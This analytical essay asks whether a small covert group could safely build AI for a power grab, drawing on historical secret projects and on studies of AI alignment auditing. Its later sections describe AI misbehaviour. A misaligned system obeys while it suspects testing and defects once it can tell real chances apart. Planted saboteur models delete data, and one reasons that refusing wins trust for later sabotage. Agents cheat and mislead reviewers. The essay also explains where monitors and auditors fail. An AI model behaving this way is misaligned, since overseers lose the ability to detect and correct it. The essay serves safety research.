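The best evidence on individuals comes from Argentina's last dictatorship. In *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations*, Scharpf and Gläßel traced all 4,287 officers who graduated from the army's academy between 1947 and 1975. Of these, 152 later served in Intelligence Battalion 601, the secret police unit that organised the disappearance of thousands of people. Scharpf and Gläßel compared each officer's graduation rank with his chance of joining the unit, controlling for factors such as his branch and the literacy rate in his home province.

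An otherwise average infantry officer had a 2.5% chance of serving in the battalion if he graduated at the top of his class and a 9% chance, 3.6 times as high, if he graduated at the bottom. Most of the worst graduates still never joined, and class rank explained only a small part of who did.

Scharpf and Gläßel attribute the pattern mainly to the officers' own ambitions. The army forced out officers it repeatedly passed over for promotion, and graduates who had performed poorly rarely got the advanced training they needed to rise. Secret police work was unpleasant and carried a stigma, so officers with good prospects avoided it. Those with poor prospects could use it to show their commitment and rescue their careers. The regime had reason to accept them because they needed its favour more than their abler colleagues did. In *The Secret Police Playbook*, the two researchers describe a book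 that adds cases from Nazi Germany, Stalin's Soviet Union and The Gambia.

This explanation applies to a covert AI project more easily than the story of the vizier does, because the leader doesn't have to reject anyone able. He only has to offer work that people with good alternatives don't want. The consequences may be worse for him than for the junta, because mediocre officers could kidnap and torture civilians, but finding a flaw that an AI system conceals is hard even for experts.

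Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) compares how well armies performed in the same wars, including those of North and South Vietnam and of Iran and Iraq. Regimes that feared coups promoted officers for loyalty, restricted training, centralised command and discouraged units from sharing information, and their soldiers fought badly. Iraq's army improved late in the war with Iran, after Saddam Hussein relaxed some of these practices. Powell (2017) cites later work by Talmadge and Vipin Narang for the general finding that measures to prevent coups substantially weaken a state's military capacity.

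Choosing loyal officers and keeping units apart usually go together, so it is hard to tell from case studies how much of the damage each one causes. A covert AI project would probably do both.

*Recouping after Coup-Proofing* argues that leaders whose efforts to prevent coups have weakened their armies look for substitutes, such as alliances or chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A plotter who has chosen loyal people over able ones has a similar reason to rely more heavily on AI.

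### Rulers who get both

Some rulers do find people who are both loyal and able. Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim (2014) studied 187 Chinese provincial leaders who held office between 1993 and 2009 in *Political Selection in China*. They counted a leader as connected if he had once worked in the same branch of the party or government at the same time as a sitting member of the Politburo Standing Committee, which decides promotions. They measured his performance by his province's economic growth.

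The average leader had a 7% chance of promotion in a given year. If growth was one standard deviation (2.4 percentage points) higher, a connected leader's chance rose by 5.3 percentage points more than an unconnected leader's. Neither connections nor fast growth helped much without the other, so the committee apparently wanted both.

Jia and colleagues suggest that shared work creates loyalty, which lets top politicians promote able people without fear of being ousted. In support, they find that the pattern is stronger when the provincial leader is much younger than his patron, and so more likely to be a follower than a rival. They find no such pattern for connections to senior politicians who don't decide promotions. But they did not measure loyalty itself, and they acknowledge other possible explanations, such as busy committee members paying more attention to people they know. The main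 result is also weaker under a statistical test suited to China's small number of provinces.

Rulers may also keep able people in posts where they pose little threat. Landry, Lü and Duan (2018), in *Does Performance Matter?*, argue that in China economic performance matters more for promotion at lower levels of government than at higher ones. The party benefits from able administrators but limits how many potential challengers reach the top. Plotters can't copy this arrangement very well, because in a group of a few dozen people even a low-ranking engineer who knows about the plot can end it.

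Other researchers doubt that the tradeoff is so strict. Dan Reiter argues in *Avoiding the Coup-Proofing Dilemma* (2020) that some leaders can tighten political control without weakening their armies. Scharpf and Gläßel cite a rival theory, in which rulers always want skilled guardians and protect themselves by limiting the guardians' resources. On that view, a ruler hires incompetent people only when he mistakes them for competent ones. Scharpf and Gläßel add that nobody has tested the competing mechanisms systematically, because the main factors are hard to measure.

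Together, these findings suggest that rulers often accept less skilled people to get loyal ones, but give up less skill when they can choose from many candidates they have known for years. The founder of an AI company may have known some of his engineers for a decade, but he has far fewer people to choose from than the Chinese Communist Party does.

### Choosing people for a covert AI project

Few people can competently investigate whether a frontier model has hidden aims, and many of those would object to a power grab. Suppose 40 people at a company have the skill and two of them would help, but the leader doesn't know which two. If he asked people at random until somebody agreed, he would get about 13 refusals on average. If each person who refused had a 10% chance of reporting him, 13 refusals would expose him about 75% of the time. He is therefore likely to approach only people he already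 trusts, whether or not they have the skill.

The story of the vizier also applies to an alignment researcher in a corporate power grab. The plot succeeds only if the AI obeys the plotters, and she is better placed than anyone to judge whether it will. If she finds that it won't, she is the first to learn that the plot is likely to fail. She can tell the leader, who may not believe her, or go to the authorities while they still have something to offer her. The skill that makes her useful to the leader also lets her see when to leave him. A less able colleague who misses the flaw will stay and sincerely assure the leader that nothing is wrong.

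People who agree to help may also be less careful than those who refuse, because people who worry a lot about misaligned AI have an extra reason to avoid a plan that would give unchecked power to an AI system no outsider has examined. Even a modest difference in willingness could considerably change the make-up of a small team.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all qualified researchers are careful and find a given flaw 40% of the time, while the other half find it 10% of the time. A team of four chosen at random would find the flaw about 68% of the time. Suppose also that 2% of the careful researchers would join a plot, compared with 10% of the others. Only one in six willing researchers would then be careful, and a team of four drawn from the willing would find the flaw about 48% of the time. Both teams are the same size, so the difference comes entirely from who is willing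 to join.

Choosing people for loyalty could also bring in some who are cautious. A careful researcher who fears misaligned AI might join because she believes that every rival would build powerful AI more recklessly, so her own leader must build it first. A persuasive leader could use that argument to recruit people like her. Such a recruit would be loyal, able and cautious, but she might also be the first to leave if she came to doubt the leader's motives or his AI.

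Loyal people can still speak up. A trusted friend of twenty years may be the only person who dares to tell a leader that he is wrong. But the less secure the leader feels, the more even that friend risks by doing so.

### Could AI workers be both loyal and able?

The main counterargument, from Forethought's account of AI-enabled coups, is that developers could make an AI workforce both "unwaveringly loyal" to one person and far more skilled than any human expert. A leader with such a workforce would not have to choose between loyalty and ability.

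If the AI is aligned with its operator, the reply is correct. The ministers in Egorov and Sonin's story are all self-interested, and differ only in how well they judge their opportunities. Unlike any servant a dictator has had, an AI that wanted only what its operator wanted would gain nothing by betraying him. It would have no career to save, and the next regime could offer it nothing better. Greater ability would therefore make it more useful to him without making it more dangerous.

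However, the prospect of such a workforce may make the remaining humans less loyal. Forethought points out that after a coup the new ruler could replace even his closest allies with AI, and an able ally might foresee this. In the earlier example, if the minister expected his job to be worth nothing after the danger had passed, he would betray the ruler at any ability above 80%, rather than 86%. A plotter who depends on human experts while he builds his AI therefore has a reason to hide from them how little he will need them later.

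The plotter also has to find out whether the AI is loyal. A ruler can learn something about a human minister from his family, his debts and how he has behaved under pressure over thirty years. A new AI system has no such history, and passing a test is weak evidence of loyalty. Someone competent has to examine its internals and training, and the plotter has to trust what that person tells him. He therefore faces the same tradeoff between loyalty and ability when he chooses the examiner.

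The plotter is still much better off, because he no longer needs hundreds of able and loyal engineers or thousands of loyal soldiers. Three good examiners might be enough to check the AI system for flaws, and a leader may well know three people who are both expert and devoted to him. But he would depend heavily on their judgement because, unlike the disloyalty of one misjudged minister, a flaw they miss may be present in every copy of the system.

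If the AI is misaligned, greater ability makes it more dangerous, as it does with the vizier. A misaligned system may face many situations that look like chances to seize control, most of them tests. Acting in a test would get it retrained or shut down, but acting on a real chance could give it what it wants. Suppose that 5% of these chances are real and that the system weighs them with the same made-up payoffs as the minister. If it can tell a test from a real chance 90% of the time, it does best to obey every time. If an upgrade raises that to 99%, it does best to act when a chance looks real, because it can then be about 84% sure that the chance is real, even though its aims have not changed. The plotter would have seen only obedience before the upgrade, and would probably have taken that as a reason to trust the next version.

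No one knows whether a real system would weigh its chances like this. A clumsy system might act too early and reveal its misalignment while the plotter could still correct it.

A plotter could protect himself by choosing a less capable AI, much as a frightened dictator chooses a mediocre minister, because a system that is poor at recognising tests is easier to check. But the kind of coup Forethought describes needs AI that is very good at strategy, and such a system is unlikely to be poor at recognising tests. The plotter could instead have a weaker AI that he trusts monitor a stronger one that he doesn't, but somebody would still have to judge whether the weaker AI could notice a betrayal.

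## What secret technical projects show about safety and quality

Nobody has documented an attempt to seize a state with secretly altered AI, so the closest evidence comes from secret projects to develop other dangerous technology. The useful questions about each project are how many people knew about it, whom its leaders excluded, which error went uncorrected, and whether secrecy was the cause.

### A cult that wanted to overthrow a state

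The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo most closely resembles a group of plotters. A small, loyal circle around its leader, Shoko Asahara, wanted to overthrow the Japanese state, and in the early 1990s it tried to make biological and chemical weapons. The biological weapons programme failed, but in 1995 members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people.

In *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), Danzig, Sageman and Leighton studied how the cult developed its weapons. They interviewed key members, including some on death row, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. When the study came out, Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, said that biological work depends on hands-on experience, while a trained chemist can rely more on written instructions, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

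Secrecy may have made that experience harder to get, because the cult could not safely ask an outside specialist what it was doing wrong. But its chemists worked under the same secrecy and their weapon killed people, so secrecy alone can't explain why the biological programme failed. Secrecy may do more damage in work that people learn mainly from experienced colleagues. Alignment is probably that kind of work, since nobody has a reliable recipe for it.

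Aum Shinrikyo could easily tell when its weapons failed, because a weapon that harms nobody has plainly not worked. A plotter whose AI is misaligned may see nothing wrong until he depends on it. Bleek concludes in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts* that even clear failures did not make the cult stop. Followers who had doubts had good reason to keep quiet, since in 1989 members had murdered a man who wanted to leave.

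### Rulers who could not monitor their own scientists

Saddam Hussein in Iraq and Muammar Gaddafi in Libya both spent years trying to get nuclear weapons. Iraq almost succeeded and Libya did not come close, according to the Wilson Center's *Unclear Physics*, which describes research by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer. In her 2016 book of the same name, summarised in Arms Control Today's *November 2016 Books of Note*, she argues that both men had weakened their state institutions to consolidate power, which left them unable to manage their nuclear programmes or monitor progress.

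Lack of money does not seem to explain the failures. Asmussen, in *Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer*, a Norwegian review of the book, notes that both programmes were well financed and had foreign help, including from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Jeremy Bernstein, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books, had long thought they failed because both rulers had mixed feelings about the weapons and cared more about preserving their regimes' ideology. An ambivalent ruler may not monitor the work closely. Bernstein also assumed that both rulers would readily have shot their physicists, which would give a physicist a strong reason to exaggerate his progress.

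In Braut-Hegghammer's account, secrecy mattered less than the damage the rulers had done to the institutions that could have told them the truth. Rulers do similar damage when they prefer loyal subordinates to able ones. A plotter who had pushed aside everyone able to judge his AI would also struggle to learn the truth about it, even if he had no need to keep it secret.

### What Chernobyl's operators did not know

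The Soviet RBMK reactor, the type that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, is a much better documented case. It had two dangerous features. When more of its cooling water boiled, the power could rise, which then boiled more water. And if operators had pulled the control rods almost all the way out, starting to reinsert them could briefly raise the power instead of lowering it. During a badly run test, the Chernobyl operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, and three seconds later alarms signalled a rapid surge in power. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) concludes that inserting the rods was probably a decisive factor, though nobody knows for certain what started the surge.

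Insiders had known about both features for years. In November 1975 an accident at the Leningrad plant damaged the first large RBMK reactor. A ministry commission understood that the design was to blame, and the institute in scientific charge of the reactor called for a faster emergency shutdown system. No RBMK plant had one when Chernobyl exploded. The official explanation for the Leningrad accident was a badly made fuel channel, and according to a later Soviet commission, the people in charge of running RBMK plants never learned the real causes. Such secrecy was apparently normal. *The Soviet Union's pre-Chernobyl nuclear safety record* counts at least 13 serious accidents at Soviet power reactors before Chernobyl. Officials covered up all of them, even from the industry's own managers and operators.

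Partly as a result, the Chernobyl operators misunderstood the rule that they keep the equivalent of at least 15 control rods in the reactor. They thought its purpose was to spread the power evenly, and did not know that the reactor became far less stable with fewer rods. Later calculations put the number just before the accident at about eight. The Leningrad operators had also gone well below 15 before their own accident, so Chernobyl's staff might have learned what the rule was for from an honest account of it.

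Secrecy explains much less about the fault in the rods. Engineers discovered it in late 1983 while starting up two new reactors, one of them the Chernobyl unit that later exploded. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants about it and said restrictions would follow, but nobody imposed any. Many people apparently thought the dangerous conditions would never arise.

News of the Leningrad accident could also have spread informally. Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina (2024), in *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)*, mention a Chernobyl engineer who was training at Leningrad at the time, though he did not see the accident. They put more weight on the pressure to meet electricity targets, which took priority over safety rules at Soviet plants. A Soviet commission makes the same complaint in a document held by the National Security Archive, although it mainly blames the operators.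 Valery Legasov, one of the expert investigators, is quoted by the Institution of Chemical Engineers as blaming the Soviet economic system and neglect by scientific managers and designers.

The reactor had many skilled builders. Experienced professionals made up about three quarters of Leningrad's staff when its first reactor started, and leading Soviet institutes designed the plant. But the project lacked an independent body that could insist on changes. Until 1984 the committee that supervised nuclear safety belonged to the ministry responsible for the reactor's design. The IAEA's advisers judged that independent review would surely have revealed the design faults. Insiders had already found them, so an outside reviewer might have helped most by refusing to let the plants run until the faults were fixed. The designers evidently had a good idea of how to fix them, because officials announced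 the main technical changes within a month and a half of the explosion.

Secrecy also delayed the explanation of the accident. At an IAEA meeting in August 1986, Soviet experts blamed the operators and did not reveal the fault in the rods. The IAEA's advisers found this account plausible. When other analysts had trouble reproducing the power surge from the Soviet data, they looked for a missing cause and proposed the effect of the rods. Soviet experts first acknowledged this effect in 1987. The outside analysts worked out from incomplete data what the designers already knew, but only after the accident gave them a reason to look.

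Officers who relied on a secretly altered military AI would be in a similar position to the Chernobyl operators. If the plotters knew of a fault that appeared only in unusual conditions, they could not easily warn the officers without revealing that they had altered the system.

### How the Manhattan Project corrected its mistakes

The US project to build an atomic bomb was secret but enormous. Perhaps 500,000 people worked on it at some point, and most did not know what they were helping to make. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) cites an estimate that between 6,000 and 10,000 scientists took part.

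Even with so much talent, the Americans needed outsiders to correct them. For two years their scientists considered only a type of uranium bomb that could not have worked, until British colleagues pointed out the problem. The British had also sent a report of their latest results, but Lyman Briggs, who then ran the American programme, filed it away without showing it to his scientists. They saw it five months later, after Mark Oliphant, a physicist from the British programme, flew over to ask why nobody had replied. One official had kept a large group of experts from learning what they needed to know by filing away a single document.

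In another case, British and German scientists both mismeasured how well graphite would work in a reactor and gave up on it. The case makes an unusually good comparison because only the British corrected their mistake, after the Americans, who had measured graphite correctly, told them. The Germans never found out and came to depend on heavy water, a scarce alternative that Allied saboteurs repeatedly destroyed.

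The secrecy that hurt the Germans here was mainly American, because the physicist Leo Szilard had persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish the correct result. But Soviet scientists had published an accurate measurement in a leading American journal in 1940, and the Germans apparently overlooked it. Publication would therefore have helped only if somebody had checked the original figure. A covert AI project could also read everything others publish, but outsiders couldn't point out a mistake it had never revealed.

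Many scientists on the American bomb project joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. *Are you really in a race?* points out that Germany had decided in 1942 against a comparable effort. Secrecy on both sides helped to keep the Americans from learning this. Ord thinks that racing was still reasonable given what they knew, though he finds it surprising how little the US and Britain spied on the German project. Plotters who wrongly believe that a rival is about to act could likewise take risks with an AI system that they would otherwise have tested for longer.

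### The fear that a test would ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller noticed that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to start a nuclear reaction in the air or the sea, which could spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group Teller worked in, told his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to take any chance of ending humanity. The group immediately did more calculations, which convinced Teller and the others that such a reaction was impossible. It had seemed possible only because Teller had started from very cautious assumptions.

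Ord credits the scientists with taking the danger seriously but criticises how they checked it. Nobody outside the project reviewed the calculations because of wartime secrecy, and the people who did them wanted the bomb to succeed. He compares this with a 1954 test in which a bomb exploded with three times the predicted power because scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory had made a wrong assumption, even though they had spent longer on their prediction and knew more about the physics than the wartime scientists had. He suggests that the wartime project could have asked one team to argue against going ahead and another to redo the analysis independently without breaking secrecy.

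*Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* defends the scientists. Some of the best physicists of their generation did the calculations and reviewed them together, and Hans Bethe later said in an interview that he had been completely certain by the time of the first test. The calculations are better evidence than Bethe's certainty, since the people who mispredicted the 1954 explosion were presumably confident too. Still, the physicists' review was a serious check by any ordinary standard, and its conclusion was right.

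Plotters could not easily do the same for AI. The physicists largely understood the laws they needed to calculate whether the reaction would sustain itself, but no comparable calculation can rule out hidden misalignment. Teller could also raise the alarm without anyone doubting his loyalty, and a member of a plot could not count on that.

German scientists faced a similar question. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg gave no final answer when asked whether a nuclear chain reaction could be controlled with certainty. Hitler disliked the idea of the earth turning into a star, but he joked that scientists might one day set the globe on fire. Speer's account, which Ord quotes, mentions no order to settle the matter. This is weak evidence of how a dictator would treat such a risk in a project he cared about, because it is one man's recollection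 and Hitler expected little from the research.

### What plotters would lack

The Manhattan Project had the president's approval and, from September 1942, top priority for resources. Over the next three years, it spent more than a hundred times as much as the American programme had in the previous three. A company's chief executive might match that spending, but could not offer staff legal protection for a power grab.

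Legal authority made recruitment much easier, because a physicist who turned down secret war work had no crime to report, unlike an engineer who refuses to join a plot. Many of the best scientists had also fled Nazi persecution and were strongly committed to defeating Germany. Plotters would be unlikely to find a comparable group of experts with such good reasons to want them to win.

The Manhattan Project's size led to leaks. Klaus Fuchs, who came with the British scientists, gave the Soviet Union detailed knowledge of one of the bomb designs. The Americans still finished their bomb, because the Soviet government used the information for its own programme and could not shut down the American one. An AI-enabled power grab might be stopped if a single participant reported it to their own government.

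The contrast is less sharp in one respect. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, the project's leaders prioritized avoiding domestic political oversight over stopping spies, and they could not be choosy about talent. But they still answered to a president who could replace them, and they could bring in a British expert when they needed one.

Scientists on the project could also object to what their leaders were doing. Szilard organised a petition asking the US to give Japan a properly informed chance to surrender before using the bomb. A panel of scientists looked for a way to demonstrate the weapon without killing anyone. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr persuaded Roosevelt to consider bringing the Soviet Union in as a partner, but Churchill blocked the idea. None of these efforts changed how the government used the bomb. Dissent worked much better on technical questions, where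 Teller and Oliphant both got a hearing. Technical dissent could help plotters find a flaw in their AI, but they might struggle to encourage it while punishing doubts about the plot itself.

### How much the comparison can support

| Project | Who knew | Who was shut out | Error that survived | Did secrecy cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo | A small, loyal circle | Most followers and outside specialists | A biological programme that failed | Perhaps in part |
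| Iraq and Libya | The rulers and selected staff | Strong supervising institutions | Poor management that the rulers could not monitor | Probably not mainly |
| RBMK reactor | Designers and ministry officials | Plant operators and independent reviewers | An unstable design | It hid the danger from operators, but did not create it |
| Manhattan Project | Thousands of scientists, often only in part | The public and most of Congress | The belief in a race with Germany | Largely |

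The answers in the last column are judgements, and other readers of the same history could reasonably disagree. In these cases, secrecy did the most harm when one group knew something that another group needed to know. Team size mattered less than expected, since the RBMK reactor had a huge workforce and its faults still remained for a decade. That weakens the claim that a small team is dangerous in itself, but it strengthens the case for reviewers who can share what they find and stop the work.

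Most of these projects also had causes of failure other than secrecy. Aum Shinrikyo lacked practical experience, Iraq and Libya had weak institutions, and Soviet designers worked with outdated computers under pressure to produce cheap electricity. A well-run covert project at a leading AI company might have none of these problems. It would probably do better than the cult, but worse than the same company working openly.

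The choice of cases exaggerates how often secret projects fail, because investigators write long reports about disasters and may never hear of a secret success. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 100 secret projects fail, and that historians learn of 90% of the failures but only 20% of the successes. They would know of 18 failures and 16 successes, so the failure rate would look like 53% instead of 20%. Britain's wartime code-breaking at Bletchley Park, which Ord recommends as another case to study, was a great success but stayed secret for about thirty years after the war, so a comparison made in 1960 would have left it out.

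Ord himself warns against relying too heavily on the atomic bomb as a guide to other technologies, and the same caution applies to the other cases. Of the four, Aum Shinrikyo had the aims most like those of a plot to seize power. The RBMK reactor is the closest match to hidden misalignment, because RBMK plants supplied electricity for more than twelve years before Chernobyl, and most of the time their operators had little reason to think that the emergency shutdown could make things worse.

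## Whether AI can replace the missing human reviewers

The leaders of earlier secret projects had to let more people in whenever they wanted more scientists. Plotters with advanced AI might avoid this, because they could have thousands of AIs look for flaws in the system they rely on without telling anyone else. A leader with three colleagues and a large data centre might then check his AI more thoroughly than any laboratory does today. In that case, secrecy would leave him with fewer colleagues but would not make his AI less safe, and most of the argument that secrecy and small teams raise the risk of misalignment would fail.

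At current prices, replacing the missing human reviewers with AI looks possible. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner put the cost of an AI agent doing alignment research at roughly $4 an hour, and they paid human researchers $150 an hour. A thousand agents running nonstop for a year would cost about $35 million, not counting the computers for their experiments. The same money would pay about 117 human researchers at that $150 rate to work full-time for a year.

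A plotter could also give alignment a larger share of his computing power than companies do. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety work. Anthropic cautions that this measure is imperfect because some safety research takes a lot of time but little computing power.

### How much research AI already does

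Anthropic estimated from internal work records, including Slack messages, that AI led 26% of its AI research in August 2026. The company rated the work on a six-level scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. At the "leads" level, AI can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for such ratings and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

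People already see very little of what these agents do. About 30,000 were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform that August. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect, and a second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 cases a week reached a human. Business Today reports that one or two transcripts per thousand were flagged, so people looked at roughly one transcript per one to two million.

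A covert team of three could read 50 transcripts a week, so its small size would reduce this kind of checking only a little. Like Anthropic, though, the team would depend on AI to pick the right 50.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August its research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, which is about 25 hours of agent time, or one agent per person running around the clock. The figure doesn't measure whether the work was useful.

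The agents still needed a lot of help. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. (OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded, and left out those with an unclear outcome.) People also set the research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

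That much steering would limit a small plot. Suppose a thousand agents each finish four such tasks a day, and half of the tasks need 15 minutes of somebody's attention (all of these figures except the half are invented). The interventions would take 500 hours a day, or about 62 people working eight hours each. Ten plotters who did nothing else could keep only about 160 agents busy. Anthropic has run into a similar limit, with human code review now its bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

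Better models may need less steering, but outsiders will find it hard to tell when that happens. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

### AI systems as auditors

In July 2025 Anthropic described three AI agents that each carry out part of an alignment audit. It tested them on models in which researchers had planted flaws, so it knew what the agents should find.

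The first agent attempted the hidden-objective test that Marks and colleagues had given to human teams. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent solved it 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early ideas. The rate rose to 42% when Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings. Four independent attempts would have done about as well if someone always recognised the right answer, so the agents probably repeated one another's mistakes, or the system sometimes lost the right answer when it combined their findings. Anthropic adds that it had developed the agent on this same test, so the 42% may overstate the agent's ability.

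The second agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher names, so it is useful only to someone who already knows what to look for. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it.

The third agent looks for trouble without being told what kind. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced. A commenter on the post noted that the agents missed two of the most dangerous behaviours, one of which was deliberately doing poor research. Ten behaviours are too few to show a pattern, but a plotter would particularly want to know if an AI was deliberately doing poor research.

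In a more realistic test in January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*) trained three versions of an internal Anthropic model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data. They mixed these with two harmless versions. Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents scenarios to draw out bad behaviour, then produced about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman, who did not know which models were which, had two hours to review the results and identified all five correctly. Petri's own scores and summary report exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

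For the other two, the tool's notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but the overall report left it out and the average scores hid it among many milder problems. Treutlein and colleagues point out that Petri would have succeeded on its own if the harmless models had behaved as well as the ones Anthropic sells.

This result is somewhat reassuring for plotters, because a single expert with an AI tool was enough, and a plot may well include one expert. But nobody had trained these saboteurs to hide. When an employee pressed one of them to release a model without permission, it wondered in its written reasoning whether the situation was a test. It noted that refusing might win it trust and more freedom for real sabotage later, and it refused. Only the written reasoning revealed this motive, so a system that did not write such thoughts down would have appeared to be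 behaving well.

Treutlein and colleagues' list of subjects for future work includes saboteurs that recognise when they are being tested. An AI auditor can write thousands of test scenarios cheaply, but if the system being tested can tell all of them from real work, the extra scenarios add no evidence.

### Fixing flaws that have a test

Once a flaw is found, it has to be removed. Chen and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do this for ten well-known failures, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to devise training methods for a small open-weight model, sharing their results on a forum and a leaderboard. A separate program scored every attempt on three to five public tests without showing the agents the questions, and rejected any method that clearly damaged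 the model's general abilities.

The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on tests the agents had not been told about, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original deception score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents, because the 28 researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score is the best of about 150 attempts. Still, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

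In another of their experiments, a slightly weaker model worked on a stronger one, which is closer to what a covert project would need. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the Opus model's alignment score reached 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. Plotters could probably do something similar with very few people, so they might end up with an AI that lies, flatters and cheats about as rarely as an honest company's product.

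People still chose the ten failures and designed the rules. Before admitting a public test, they read roughly 25 of its questions and 25 of a model's responses. Claude models did much of the remaining work, including checking the agents' code and grading the open-ended audits.

The automatic monitor, which also ran on Opus 4.8, found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent had re-run the same method in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer. This is good evidence that a model can catch copies of itself, but the results don't reveal how many cases the monitor missed. METR also found that agents involved in the Hugging Face attack had faked some of their records.

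Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have no way to measure improvement on a failure that has no test, either because the failure is new or because it seemed too minor in weaker models. Hidden misalignment is almost by definition a failure without a test. Automated research may therefore help plotters most with the flaws they would have noticed anyway.

### Research questions with no score

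Looking for a flaw that nobody has described is more like open-ended research, which AI agents are much worse at. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. The agents ran on Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and time on powerful processors. The graders scored one result 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

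The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, with people intervening to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable papers. But the agents abandoned promising ideas after small, weak experiments, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the model budget unspent.

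One of their mistakes would be especially dangerous in a search for hidden aims. An agent was looking for signals inside a model that would reveal when new data no longer resembled its training data. It tried six, found none that helped, and concluded that no signal of this kind would help, which one author called "a huge leap". An agent would be making the same error if it tried six ways of detecting a hidden aim and then declared the system safe, and a leader in a hurry might be glad to accept its conclusion.

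AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human experts later raised, and the agents' built-in reviewer never accepted a draft. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the work. Kirgis and colleagues caution that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have appeared to do just as well.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written what they were reading. A repeat of one study with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result, but stronger models have come out since, and progress can be very fast. AI systems went from reproducing about 20% of the published results in one benchmark in 2024 to saturating it fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. AI good enough to plan a coup will presumably be better at research too, so these rejections count more heavily against a covert project today than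 against one in a few years. They are also little evidence of whether a better AI researcher would be honest.

### Mistakes that models share

More AI reviewers help only if they notice different things. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how hundreds of models answered multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

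Pairs of models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often than other pairs. So did pairs of more accurate models, even from different developers. Kim and colleagues note that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, a plotter who gathers the best models available may get less variety than he expects.

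Kim and colleagues also had some models grade others. A grader marked a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, sometimes by more when they came from its own developer. It underrated more accurate models because it could not recognise right answers it had missed.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors always rose and fell together. Some correlation is unavoidable, since two independent forecasters who both give an unlikely event a 10% chance will both be far off if it happens. People also often fall for the same tempting wrong answer. None of these studies tested whether models overlook the same hidden aims, so they only make it more plausible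 that AI reviewers share blind spots.

Copies of a single model also tend to have the same ideas. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy used the same basic technique, which came from one influential paper. The agents could switch when another method scored better, but agents searching for hidden aims would have no score to show them that another method works better.

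The detection formula used earlier shows how this affects a very large workforce. As before, suppose that half of all flaws are invisible to everyone in a pool of reviewers, and that each reviewer has a 5% chance of finding each of the other flaws. Copies of one model count as a single pool.

| Reviewers | Chance of finding a given flaw |
|---|---|
| 10 copies of one model | 20% |
| 1,000 copies | 50% |
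| 100,000 copies | 50% |
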